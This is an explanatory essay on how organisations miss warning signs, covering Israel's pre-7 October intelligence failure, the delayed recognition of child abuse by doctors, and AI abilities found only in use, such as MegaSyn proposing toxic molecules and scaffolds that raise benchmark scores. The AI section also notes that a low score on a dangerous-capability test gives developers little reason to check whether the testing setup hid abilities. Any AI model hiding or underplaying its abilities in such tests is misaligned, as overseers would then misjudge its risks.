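Israel had Hamas's plan for the attack of 7 October 2023 more than a year in advance. The New York Times revealed this in late 2023 in an investigation that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago*. The Israeli army called the document, which was about 40 pages long, "Jericho Wall". It gave no date, but it described what Hamas went on to do. Hamas would open with a barrage of rockets, use drones to knock out the cameras and automatic machine guns along the border, and send gunmen across on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. One of the main objectives was to overrun the base at Re'im, the headquarters of the Gaza Division, which guarded that border.

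The Israeli army obtained a detailed version of Hamas's attack plan in May 2022 and had received a more conceptual one in 2018, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*. Ynet's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* adds that Israeli intelligence dismissed the 2018 version as unrealistic. According to DW, however, the army's own inquiry found that military intelligence did not know of the plan in May 2021, when Hamas considered carrying it out. These accounts seem to conflict, but perhaps the army did not count the 2018 outline as the plan.

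In 2022, analysts in the Gaza Division wrote that Hamas had decided on a raid "unprecedented in its scope". They also called the plan a "compass", meaning that it described a goal Hamas had not yet reached. In an interview with Brangham and Sagalyn, Adam Goldman, one of the reporters on the investigation, compared this reading to the way people regard a military five-year plan. It was a defensible first reading, since armies write plans that they never use.

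Hamas's plan was far larger than anything Israel had prepared for. According to Ynet, Southern Command's most extreme scenario for a surprise attack assumed that several dozen attackers would cross at six to eight points. Goldman recalled that Hamas's plan involved up to 2,000 commandos.

| | Crossing points | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Command's most extreme scenario | 6 to 8 | several dozen |
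| The Jericho Wall plan | 60 | up to about 2,000 |
| The attack of 7 October 2023 | 114 | about 5,500 |

The army's total includes everyone it believes crossed the border, so it is not strictly comparable with the number of commandos in the plan. An officer who compared the plan with the scenario could conclude either that the scenario was too small or that the plan was unrealistic. Most senior officers who discussed the plan took it for a guide to building up forces.

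### The analyst's warning

On 6 July 2023 a veteran analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, emailed colleagues about a Hamas exercise. Dozens of commandos had practised shooting down Israeli aircraft and capturing a kibbutz and a military training base while senior commanders watched. The exercise had used the same Quran verse that opens Jericho Wall, Hamas's attack plan. She wrote that the exercise fully matched the plan and that Hamas was building the capacity to carry it out.

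Her superior praised the analysis but called the scenario "totally imaginative" and did not accept the exercise as a sign that Hamas could do it. "In short, let's wait patiently," he wrote. She replied that Israel had been through something similar on its southern front fifty years earlier, when another scenario had seemed imaginary. Some colleagues supported her. The New York Times described the superior as a colonel, but the Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*, from October 2026, identifies him as a lieutenant colonel and the division's intelligence officer.

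The exercise showed less than a real attack would have, because nobody in it had to get through Israel's border fence. But the officer could have asked which abilities Hamas still lacked and then looked for signs of them. According to Ynet, a later review led by the retired general Sami Turgeman found that in the year before the war Hamas had improved its ability to fire explosive drones at observation posts and to breach the barrier. The plan needed these two abilities more than most others, and the review listed the improvements among the early signs that the army had not fully addressed.

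Israel might not have acted even if he had agreed with her. The New York Times traced all the failures to one belief, that Hamas was unable to mount such an attack and would be afraid to try. Either half of this belief was enough to make an invasion seem remote. In July the analyst challenged only the half about Hamas's ability. She gave no date, and she did not dispute the prevailing view that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, did not want a war.

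She went further in an email from late September or early October, quoted by the Institute for Defense Analyses. She wrote that Hamas was determined to carry out the plan and had forces who had practised it and knew how to do it, and that "It is no longer a plan only on paper." The Jerusalem Post reports that the intelligence officer told her a raid was unlikely and put off the discussion until after the holiday of Sukkot. Hamas attacked on Simchat Torah, the festival that ends the Sukkot season.

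According to testimony that Ynet describes, only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers insisted that the plan was ready for use. They reached this correct conclusion from much the same material their superiors had. A sensible officer might still have rejected it, because intelligence services receive many warnings that come to nothing. The published accounts give no count of the equally confident warnings that the Gaza Division had rightly dismissed.

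### What the army watched and whom it told

There is better evidence for 2023 than for 1973 that a belief about the enemy's ability affected what intelligence the army collected. According to The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*, the army's study of its own assumptions found that it had considered rockets the greatest threat from Gaza and Hamas's ability to invade "very limited". Senior officers told the later inquiry that most intelligence resources had therefore gone to the rockets. As a result, the army knew more about Hamas's rockets than about its infantry. The belief was not the only cause, because earlier operational shortcomings against rockets had also led the army to direct resources there.

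The army thought an invasion would be difficult because of the fence and because it wrongly believed it had destroyed much of Hamas's tunnel network in 2021. Hamas had meanwhile switched from tunnels to an assault above ground. According to Ynet, it developed Jericho Wall in response to Israel's underground barrier. Egypt had similarly avoided Israel's air power in 1973 by choosing a kind of war that did not require it to win in the air. In both cases Israel correctly identified an obstacle but kept judging the enemy by whether it could overcome that obstacle, even after the enemy had found a way around it.

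The same belief probably slowed the plan's progress up the chain of command. The Operations Directorate discussed it only twice in 2022. That November, a Southern Command document of about 60 pages gave one page to a large above-ground assault, which it called a "raid" rather than an "invasion". Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, has said that nobody told him about the plan until late October, after the war had begun, although he had run both Military Intelligence and Southern Command. Some senior officers who did read it never learned of the 2018 version, so they could not tell that Hamas had been working on it for five years. Officers who think a plan is a distant aspiration have little reason to brief a new chief on it, but this is an inference about their motives, and secrecy or carelessness could have had the same result.

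The army's study found no meaningful attempt over the years to ask "Where are we wrong?" Military Intelligence did have a devil's advocate unit, created after 1973 to argue against the prevailing view. The army also set up red teams in the weeks before the 2023 attack, but they largely agreed with that view.

Turgeman's committee, which reported in November 2025, concluded that the army had collected enough high-quality information to justify an alert if its analysts had handled it professionally, according to Israel National News. This conclusion is closer to Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor than to Kahn's. The committee also found some of the army's own investigations unsatisfactory and said that nobody had adequately examined the handling of Jericho Wall. The army then appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to examine it.

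Numa was still investigating in July 2026, when he said publicly that the army had failed for nearly a decade to understand plans "placed at our doorstep". He was also shocked that some units had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture, according to a second report by Israel National News. Neither his inquiry nor Turgeman's covers the political leadership, and an inquiry confined to soldiers will tend to find the causes in the army. But Israel also had political reasons to regard Hamas as contained. The government treated Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah as the greater threats and hoped that better living conditions in Gaza would keep the peace. Hamas encouraged the idea by negotiating for permits that let Palestinians work in Israel.

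### The night of 6 October 2023

According to the military investigation described in *October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026), at least five signs reached Military Intelligence and Southern Command during the last night before the attack. Dozens of SIM cards came into use across Gaza. Rocket units moved in unusual ways, anti-tank units changed their deployment, and senior Hamas officials behaved suspiciously. Hamas's military commander, Mohammed Deif, entered a tunnel the group had prepared as an emergency shelter. Officers considered each sign separately and found an explanation that made it seem less important.

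The error is easier to see with illustrative numbers. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night was one in a thousand, and each sign was three times as likely on the eve of an attack as on an ordinary night. A single sign would raise the chance to about 0.3 per cent, which an officer might well ignore. Five independent signs would multiply the odds by 243 and raise the chance to about 20 per cent. The real signs were not fully independent, since a single exercise or a general alert in Hamas could have produced several of them. But even a much smaller increase would have justified waking more people.

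Forty-five SIM cards came into use between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. Agents of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, dismissed this because a similar number had been activated at the same time the year before, according to the agency's inquiry as reported by Michigan Public (2025). Those earlier activations may have coincided with an abandoned attack. Ynet reports that Hamas first planned to invade during the Jewish High Holidays of 2022, although another Ynet report dates the earlier attempts to the spring holidays. In 1973, earlier Egyptian exercises had similarly reassured the directorate.

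The Shin Bet noted in a message that night that the SIM cards, along with other signs, could point to an offensive by Hamas. At 4:30 in the morning its chief briefed his deputies, and a team went south to meet a possible infiltration. This response was suited to a small raid, which was all Israel thought Hamas capable of.

As in 1973, officers also worried about exposing their sources. The army's report says they decided not to raise the alert level partly to protect highly valuable sources, according to the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*. A visible alert might have shown Hamas what Israel could hear, and officers who expected at most a small raid had less reason to take that risk.

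## Doctors who saw the injuries of abused children without recognising them

For about sixteen years, American doctors explained away X-rays of injured infants, much as Israeli officers explained away five signs of an attack in a single night. The radiologist John Caffey described unexplained broken bones in infants in 1946, but it took until 1962 for the paediatrician C. Henry Kempe and four colleagues to convince the profession that parents were causing many such injuries. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick later opened *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995) with this case, and it became a standard example of how trained people can see a signal and not recognise it.

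The doctors failed to recognise abuse by parents, which is different from missing a new ability in a machine. But they had recorded the signal and some had noticed it, so the case isolates the third of the four steps, interpretation, better than Pearl Harbor or the Israeli attacks.

### Fractures without a history

Many of the infants also had subdural bleeding, or bleeding beneath the tough outer membrane around the brain. Doctors had long known this condition as pachymeningitis, meaning inflammation of that membrane. *From Pachymeningitis Hemorrhagica to Abusive Head Trauma*, a history of the diagnosis, describes a 1930 review by a doctor named Sherwood, who also reported nine new cases. In adults, doctors could often find an injury that had started the bleeding, but in infants they had blamed practically every common infection without convincing evidence for any. Burhans and Gerstenberger,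 who wrote before Sherwood, thought that bleeding at the back of the eye made the diagnosis practically certain. So doctors could identify the condition with some confidence while being wrong about its cause, and its name led them to look for a disease.

Caffey's 1946 paper described six infants with long-standing subdural bleeding and a total of 23 long-bone fractures. No parent reported an accident that would explain the fractures, and Caffey found no bone disease that would make them likely. He concluded that some injury had broken the bones but that "the traumatic episodes and the causal mechanism remain obscure". One infant was unwanted by both parents, and Caffey wrote that this raised the question of deliberate ill-treatment but that he had too little evidence to settle it. He had therefore suggested the correct explanation in the first paper, but for only one of the six infants.

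It was reasonable for John Caffey to keep looking for a disease, because only a year before, he and a colleague, Frederic Silverman, had described a new bone disease in infants.

Silverman came closer in 1953. He carefully questioned the parents of three such infants, who then described injuries they had not mentioned at first. He wrote that parents might fail to notice an injury, forget it, be reluctant to admit it, or inflict it and then deny it. Two years later, Paul Woolley and William Evans in Detroit reported that many of these infants came from troubled households and that new fractures stopped appearing once the infants were removed from those homes. This was close to a decisive test, because if disease had caused the fractures, new ones should have kept appearing in hospital. Any hospital could have run the test in 1946 with the X-ray machine it already had.

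### A name and a survey

Kempe and his colleagues called the condition "the battered-child syndrome" in the Journal of the American Medical Association in July 1962. They defined it as a "clinical condition in young children who have received serious physical abuse" (quoted in Hektoen International, 2022). They told doctors to consider it in any child with a fracture, subdural bleeding, poor weight gain, swelling or bruising, in any child who died suddenly, and wherever the injuries did not match the parents' account. The last criterion mattered a great deal because it treated the lack of a good explanation from the parents as a finding, whereas Caffey had treated it as a gap in his information.

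The paper also included a survey of hospitals. Seventy-one of them reported 302 suspected cases in one year, of whom 33 children died and 85 suffered permanent brain damage. Kempe asked prosecutors as well, and 77 district attorneys knew of 447 cases over a similar period. (The two counts may overlap.)

The hospitals averaged about four cases each per year, which would have been spread among several doctors, and this helps explain how each doctor could have missed the pattern. A paediatrician might have seen one such child a year and explained each case separately. But somebody in each of these hospitals must have suspected abuse by 1961, or there would have been no cases to report, so Kempe was mostly gathering existing suspicions that nobody had added up.

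The number of reported child abuse cases grew very quickly after 1962. Weick, using figures from the sociologist Ron Westrum, gives estimates of 7,000 cases in 1967, 60,000 in 1972 and 500,000 in 1976. Rising violence surely can't explain all of this increase. By 1967 every American state had passed a law on reporting child abuse. These laws created a duty to report and an office to report to, and definitions widened to include neglect and sexual abuse. The increase therefore reflects much more than doctors learning to recognise abuse in X-rays, and we can't use it to work out how many cases they had overlooked before.

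Kempe thought the name he chose had made a difference. He recalled in 1971 that he had talked about child abuse and inflicted injury for ten years and few people had paid attention, so he chose a phrase he knew would make people angry. He may well have been right, but the phrase appeared together with the survey, and Hektoen International notes that the journal's editorial board endorsed the article. The case therefore cannot show how much difference the phrase made on its own.

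### Weick's account of sensemaking

Weick divides the doctors' sensemaking, the work of deciding what an ambiguous event is, into stages. Someone notices a cue that does not fit, in this case fractures without an accident. He looks back over earlier cases, finds similar ones, and offers an explanation plausible enough to publish. The article then becomes part of what other people have to interpret. Whether they accept the explanation depends on whom they talk to and on whether accepting it would damage their idea of themselves as competent. Caffey published in a radiology journal, and radiologists had little contact with paediatricians and less with families.

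Two parts of the theory apply well beyond medicine. First, once people have an explanation plausible enough to act on, they don't usually keep looking for the true one. Weick liked to illustrate this with a story, which may not be true, about soldiers lost in the Alps who found their way out with a map of the Pyrenees. The map got them moving, and then they saw landmarks and could correct their course. The doctors also acted on a wrong explanation, but they got no such correction. They set the bone and sent the child home, and if the child was hurt again, the parents could go to another hospital.

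The second is that people partly create the situation they then have to make sense of, a point that Psych Safety's *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* takes from a 2005 review by Weick and two co-authors. A doctor who accepted that a baby had rolled off a bed would write this in the notes. The next doctor would read that the baby had fallen before, and would have a little more reason to believe the next report of a fall. *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (Weick, 2020), an essay looking back on his work, lists self-validating prophecy and a partiality toward similarity among the features of human understanding that he most wanted to stress.

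The theory's weakness is that it fits almost any outcome. If paediatricians had taken up Caffey's hint in 1947, Weick could have described that as sensemaking too. Psych Safety cautions that the theory explains more afterwards than it predicts, and an observer in 1950 could not have used it to work out how much longer doctors would take to recognise the abuse.

### The fallacy of centrality

In a 1982 article on hidden events, Westrum described a narrower idea that is easier to test, the "fallacy of centrality": well-placed experts assume that they would know if something were happening, so they conclude from not knowing about it that it is not happening. Paediatricians saw more injured infants than anybody and talked to the parents every day. Westrum suggested that they resisted the diagnosis partly because they could not believe they had so badly misjudged how dangerous those parents were.

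This reasoning makes sense only if the doctor would probably have heard of any cases, as with the listening devices in Egypt. If he is 95 per cent sure that he would have, hearing of none should cut his odds that abuse is occurring to a twentieth of what they were. But parents who injure a child have good reason to hide it, and if his real chance of hearing was 10 per cent, he should have lowered the odds by only a tenth.

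An expert's beliefs also affect his chance of hearing about a problem. A paediatrician who thinks that parents do not break their children's bones will not ask about it, so he is less likely to be told, but he remains just as confident that he would have heard. Weick added that this fallacy should be worst in well-connected organisations, because people who hear about most things quickly find it hardest to imagine that they have missed one. This is plausible, but neither he nor Westrum measured it.

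### Elaborating, defending and replacing a frame

The psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how experienced people make decisions under pressure, gave a more detailed account of what goes on in one person's head. He introduced it with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman in 2006. *Data-Frame Theory*, on Klein's website, summarises it as "fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data". A few striking observations bring a frame to mind, and the frame then determines which further observations the person counts as data and where they look for them.

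According to Klein, people then do one of several things:

- They elaborate the frame, by filling in details and looking for what it leads them to expect. A doctor who suspects a bone disease orders tests for scurvy, rickets and syphilis.
- They question it when something violates an expectation, for example when all three tests come back negative.
- They defend it by explaining the violation away. The disease may be a new one, or the parents may have missed a fall.
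- They compare it with a rival frame, or replace it. Replacing a frame often means going back for data that the old one had led them to discard.

Kempe's paper is a good example of discarded data that proved informative. The parents' own accounts had seemed useless to doctors trying to work out how a bone broke, but they were very informative about whether somebody was lying.

Klein does not think defending a frame is a mistake in itself. Most odd observations come from faulty tests or coincidence, and a doctor who gave up a diagnosis at each one would never treat anybody. But a good defence and a bad one feel the same to the person making them. Experience does not remove this difficulty. According to a reader's comment on *How Experts Sensemake* that summarises the research, experts and novices go through the same cycles of building, questioning, elaborating and replacing frames. Experts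 do have more frames to choose from. In 1950 paediatricians had many frames for bone disease, but hardly any had one for injury by a parent.

In *FOCUS*, a technical report for the US Army, Sieck, Klein and colleagues concluded that the data appeared to support the model and that the model was useful for military purposes. However, they worked for Klein's own company. The model also has some of the looseness of Weick's theory, because it covers what people may do with an anomaly but not how large the anomaly has to be before they give up the frame.

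### Did the doctors really not know?

The doctors may have recognised abuse and kept quiet, though Weick, Westrum and Klein all assume that they failed to recognise it. In *The "Discovery" of Child Abuse* (1977), the sociologist Stephen Pfohl listed four obstacles. Doctors did not know of abuse as a possible diagnosis, they were unwilling to believe it of parents, they were bound by confidentiality and feared being sued, and they did not want to be drawn into criminal cases they could not control. Only the first of these is pure ignorance. Pfohl thought radiologists made the discovery partly because they worked with X-ray films and seldom met the parents, who were in practice a paediatrician's clients.

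There is good evidence that people knew about cruelty to children. The French forensic doctor Ambroise Tardieu described dozens of cases in 1860, New York had had a society for preventing it since 1875, and the 77 district attorneys Kempe surveyed knew of hundreds of cases. A paediatrician who read newspapers knew that some parents beat their children, but he wasn't in the habit of considering this when he looked at an X-ray, and starting to do so would have had disadvantages for him.

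Kempe and his co-authors wrote that many doctors "attempt to obliterate such suspicions from their minds", even when the circumstances were plain, and that doctors find it hard to take on the role of a policeman. Pushing a suspicion away falls between failing to recognise abuse and knowingly keeping quiet about it. A doctor who does this has had the suspicion, so he is not blind in the way that Westrum's expert is. But he will not write it down either, so an outsider could not tell from the records which of the two had examined the child.

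Reports jumped after the reporting laws passed, but this doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The laws generally protected doctors who reported in good faith from being sued, so a jump would be expected if fear of a lawsuit had been the main obstacle. But the laws also made reporting a duty, and they followed the publicity that had taught doctors what to look for, so the jump fits the other explanations too.

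Weick came to think that interpretation depends on what people can do. In a 2003 interview with Harvard Business Review, which Knowt's *Sense and Reliability* summarises, he argued that paediatricians and radiologists in Colorado recognised abuse only once social workers had joined their teams and could offer a response. A doctor who can only send the child home has a strong reason not to suspect abuse. If this is right, the third and fourth steps from a signal to a response are not separate, and an organisation will get fewer findings from staff who cannot act on them. Weick's evidence was an anecdote, however, and he did not compare hospitals with and without social workers.

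Doctors probably stayed silent for a mixture of reasons that changed over time. In 1946 even Caffey, who thought of abuse, could not support the diagnosis. By the late 1950s the evidence was in print and doctors who stayed silent had less excuse, so reluctance and legal caution probably explain more of the delay. But brittle bone disease also causes fractures that parents cannot explain, and doctors who have learned to expect abuse have sometimes accused innocent families.

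### A broken bag in the emergency room

Marlys Christianson, a physician who studies organisations at the University of Toronto, analysed a simulation centred on a broken device. Recognising that equipment is broken doesn't require accusing anyone, so the simulation removes most of the rival explanations.

Nineteen emergency teams treated the same simulated patient, a young boy with worsening breathing trouble. They could order blood tests and X-rays and consult specialists. The bag they used to pump oxygen into his lungs was broken, and unless they replaced it he would get worse and eventually go into cardiac arrest. The Rotman School of Management's *Two essential traits of high-performing teams* reports that eight teams found the fault and replaced the bag within five minutes. The others took longer or never did. An earlier conference paper by Christianson and Rudolph (2010) reports that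 58 per cent of emergency teams reached the correct diagnosis, in times ranging from 30 seconds to 16 minutes. That percentage fits eleven teams out of nineteen, so these may be the same teams, in which case eight never found the fault.

The signal was hard to read because a boy being treated with a broken bag looks like a boy whose illness is getting worse, and the teams had come to treat an illness. Psychologists' terms for such lapses include functional fixedness (trouble seeing a familiar object in a new role) and inattentional blindness (missing something in plain sight while attending to something else). Christianson was more interested in how the teams recovered.

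Christianson (2019), in *More and Less Effective Updating*, analysed video recordings of the teams in detail. "Updating" is her word for revising a provisional interpretation as new cues come in. Members of the faster teams noticed changes in the boy's condition, told each other about them and checked whether the others saw the same thing. They soon listed possible causes and tested them one by one, watching for the effect of each test. The slower teams overlooked cues or did not confirm them, took longer to think of causes, and then delayed testing them, often because a patient-care task came first.

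That last difference is the most useful one. The slower teams were busy with care the boy needed, and he needed more of it the longer the bag stayed broken. Christianson calls the skill of balancing this care with working out what is wrong "trajectory management". The IT administrator at the hypothetical letting firm has the same problem when she resets the bookkeeper's password and closes the ticket, because other tickets are waiting that also need her attention.

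Christianson compared what teams did on their own and did not assign some of them to confirm cues or test early, so her study cannot show that these practices made teams faster. More skilled clinicians might do both and also spot a broken bag sooner for other reasons. Every team had a broken bag, so the study also cannot show how much time a team would waste by suspecting equipment that works. She recommends that teams set times in advance to stop and review their progress. This follows naturally from what she saw, but the simulation did not test it.

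A second simulation suggests that doctors fail more often by switching between frames without properly checking them than by clinging to one. Jenny Rudolph gave anaesthetists in training a simulated patient who developed a standard emergency during an operation, and Christianson and Rudolph report that only 23 per cent diagnosed it properly. Another 28 per cent could not let go of an earlier, mistaken diagnosis, as the paediatricians could not let go of bone disease. A further 5 per cent had trouble thinking of any diagnosis to test. The largest group, 44 per cent, thought of several and moved from one to the next without properly checking any of them. Giving this group another frame would probably not have helped, because they already had several.

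## AI abilities that came to light only in use, 2020 to 2026

AI developers have learned about some abilities of their own systems from outsiders, although they can test those systems whenever they like, which the US Navy could not do with Japan's torpedoes. One drug company did not discover that its software could design chemical weapons until conference organizers asked about misuse. Academics more than quadrupled a language model's score on one set of arithmetic problems by adding a sentence to each question.

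### A question from a conference

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases, has an AI program called MegaSyn that proposes new molecules as possible medicines. In 2020 a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how somebody might misuse such software. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to try it, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Running on a computer from 2015, the software proposed 40,000 substances in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules that might be toxic.

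The scientists had not considered misuse before, even during their own projects on Ebola and neurotoxins. They associated security with laboratories that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, and they worked almost entirely on computers.

They thought of the software as an aid to medicine, which explains the oversight better than more ordinary causes do. They understood the program thoroughly, nobody withheld anything from them, and the test took one night. This account rests on their own recollection, though it does not flatter them. They had not reviewed who else might want the software and for what, and nothing in their training or the rules of their field required them to.

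Watching the software more closely would probably not have helped. Urbina said the run "wasn't any different from something we had done before". An administrator would have seen a familiar program producing its usual kind of list, and only someone who looked up the molecules could have told that this list was dangerous.

Experts disagree about how much the result matters in practice. The team made none of the substances and chose not to refine the list. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, pointed out that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve what seemed possible in theory. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought the software's speed could still help somebody make a weapon. Either way, the makers had not known what their program could produce. Once they knew, they quickly published a commentary and briefed the White House's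 science office.

### Programs from a model of prose

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. It was trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, rather than for a narrow purpose such as finding medicines, and people who got access tried it on whatever occurred to them. Gwern's *GPT-3* collects some of their discoveries. Harley Turan found that it could match emoji with plausible colour codes, and Sharif Shameem found that it could write code for web pages from a description in plain English.

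OpenAI's own researchers had also seen GPT-3 write simple programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) recalled in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that this was exciting because GPT-3 "was not explicitly trained for code generation". Its training text included programs that people had posted online, so it had learned to predict code along with everything else.

A formal test could easily have missed GPT-3's ability to program. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 programming problems, called HumanEval, and ran each finished program to see whether it worked. GPT-3 solved none of them. A test that is much too hard for a system can barely distinguish a weak ability from none, so a developer with only this result might have concluded that GPT-3 could not program. People who gave it easier requests had already seen it do so.

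OpenAI then trained GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of public Python code and called the result Codex, which solved 28.8 per cent of the problems. Codex probably owed most of its skill to the new data rather than to an ability already present in GPT-3. Chen and colleagues found, to their surprise, that starting from an existing language model made training faster but did not make the final model better. The simple programs that GPT-3 wrote without such training are better evidence of an ability that nobody had planned.

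Codex could do much more than its first score suggested. Given 100 attempts at each problem, it solved 70.2 per cent, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passed the tests. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. One problem in the paper had a success rate of 0.005, so a single attempt would almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 39 per cent.

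Making many attempts helps a user only if there is a way to pick out a correct one. A version of Codex with some extra training solved 37.7 per cent of the problems on the first try and 77.5 per cent when the researchers used tests to choose among 100 attempts. When they instead chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved only 44.5 per cent. A user who tries many times and can reliably check the answers can therefore find abilities that a tester who asks once will miss.

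GPT-3 is weak evidence that operators miss capabilities because they regard a system as a tool. OpenAI had not tested the model broadly enough to know in advance that it could program. But it collected the code for Codex the same month it announced GPT-3, so it was interested in programming very early. People with no fixed idea of what the model was for found the ability quickly, as the hypothesis predicts, but nobody can compare them with a similar group who had been told that GPT-3 was only for prose.

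### One added sentence

The next discovery needed no new training. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) took a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and added "Let's think step by step" before each answer. The model then wrote out some reasoning, which the researchers gave back to it in a second request that asked for the final answer.

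| Test | Percentage correct without the sentence | Percentage correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (sums with several steps) | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics in words) | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| Tracking a coin through four possible flips | 12.8 | 91.4 |
| AddSub (simple addition and subtraction) | 72.2 | 69.6 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8 | 64.6 |

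The sentence helped most with problems that took several steps and did not help with questions of everyday knowledge. Part of the gain came from how the researchers asked for the answer. The coin question is whether the coin is still heads up, so guessing should get about half right, yet the model scored only 12.8 per cent without the sentence. When Kojima and colleagues instead ended the question with "The answer is", that score rose to 53.8 per cent. The model had presumably been failing to answer in the expected form. On MultiArith, the gain remained large after the same change, with scores of 22.7 per cent without the sentence and 79.3 per cent with it.

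Kojima and colleagues suggest that nobody had published this earlier because researchers assumed the models were few-shot learners, systems that pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Earlier papers had shown that examples with written-out reasoning raised scores a great deal, but they had not reported a baseline without examples, which would have been easy to run. The assumption seems to have narrowed what researchers measured, but it was a technical theory and had nothing to do with whether the models were tools or agents.

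Some users of GPT-3 had explored the same idea informally. The online post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* describes getting GPT-3 to carry out an algorithm through dialogue, and a later comment calls it an early example of "inner-monologues". One participant in the discussion had nearly given up several times because the right prompts were hard to find. People who test a model with ordinary questions can go a long time without discovering an ability that depends on such a prompt.

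### Why the same weights can do more

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they normally stay fixed after release. The model uses them to assign a probability to every possible next word, given all the text so far. Users cannot change the weights of a model they rent, but they can change the probabilities by changing the text. The model also does only a limited amount of calculation before each word. To answer a five-step arithmetic problem at once, it must fit all five steps into that calculation. If it writes down the result of each step, it can use that result in the next.

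Scaffolds extend this by repeatedly giving the model useful text. A scaffold can run a program the model has written and return the error message, or keep notes from an earlier stage of a long task. Even a moderate improvement in accuracy at each step can have a large effect on a long task. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the whole task about once in 200 attempts (0.9<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.005). If a scaffold raises the figure for each step to 99 per cent by letting the model catch most of its mistakes, it will complete the task about 60 per cent of the time. To an operator who looks only at finished tasks, a new ability will seem to have appeared suddenly.

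Strictly speaking, the weights that Kojima and colleagues used already had the capability, and the added sentence only supplied the right conditions. When a scaffold supplies tools, it makes less sense to credit the weights alone. A model that can write a search program and a computer that can run it will together solve puzzles that the model could not solve by itself.

### Puzzle games in 2026

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) documents a recent case. ARC-AGI-3, published by ARC Prize, is a set of puzzle games on a grid. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on the benchmark, although it had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

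Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI found this odd, looked at the model's attempts, and saw that the official scaffold discarded its private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The scaffold also deleted the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings that OpenAI already used in ChatGPT and its coding product. One keeps the reasoning, and the other summarises the history before it grows too large. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. (The official 7.8 per cent came from a different set of games.) OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

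OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for a better score, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just taken the lead with 30.2 per cent (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). ARC Prize later confirmed the effect with a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the standard scaffold, which carries forward only notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserves its reasoning and condenses long histories. Across six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the standard scaffold and were at least 96 per cent with the other.

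Other companies have achieved similar gains with models they did not build. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports results with Claude Opus 4.6 on the day the benchmark came out. In Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 5 could search a log of the game and run its own programs. It wrote 734 scripts across 25 games and completed every level.

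| Model | Plain scaffold | Richer scaffold | Who ran the richer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 36.1% | Symbolica |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% | Strands Agents |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |

Only the two OpenAI models clearly played the same games with both scaffolds, and Symbolica's score is unverified. A scaffold may also help with little besides puzzle games. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, therefore rules out scaffolds built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Strands scaffold falls between these two categories because it combines general tools with files and instructions arranged for these games.

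The practice is older than ARC-AGI-3. On the previous version of the benchmark, the company Poetiq used software that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro check and refine its answers. This raised the model's score from 31 per cent (TechTalks, *Beyond raw intelligence*, 2025) to 54 per cent (verified by ARC Prize, 2025). *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls the emergence of such refinement loops the defining theme of 2025.

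ARC Prize's plain scaffold gives every company's model the same conditions and makes weaknesses easier to see. But somebody who wants to know what customers can do with a model needs to test it in the configuration they use, and the official results for GPT-5.6 Sol did not include such a test. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. A score also goes out of date when somebody writes a better scaffold, which is a reason to retest a model that has not changed.

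Bigio and Sanders found the fault because the low score didn't match what they had seen the model do elsewhere, and because OpenAI wanted a higher one. In a test for dangerous abilities, a low score is good news for the developer, who then has less reason to read through the failed attempts and check whether the scaffold caused them.

### The update that flattered its users

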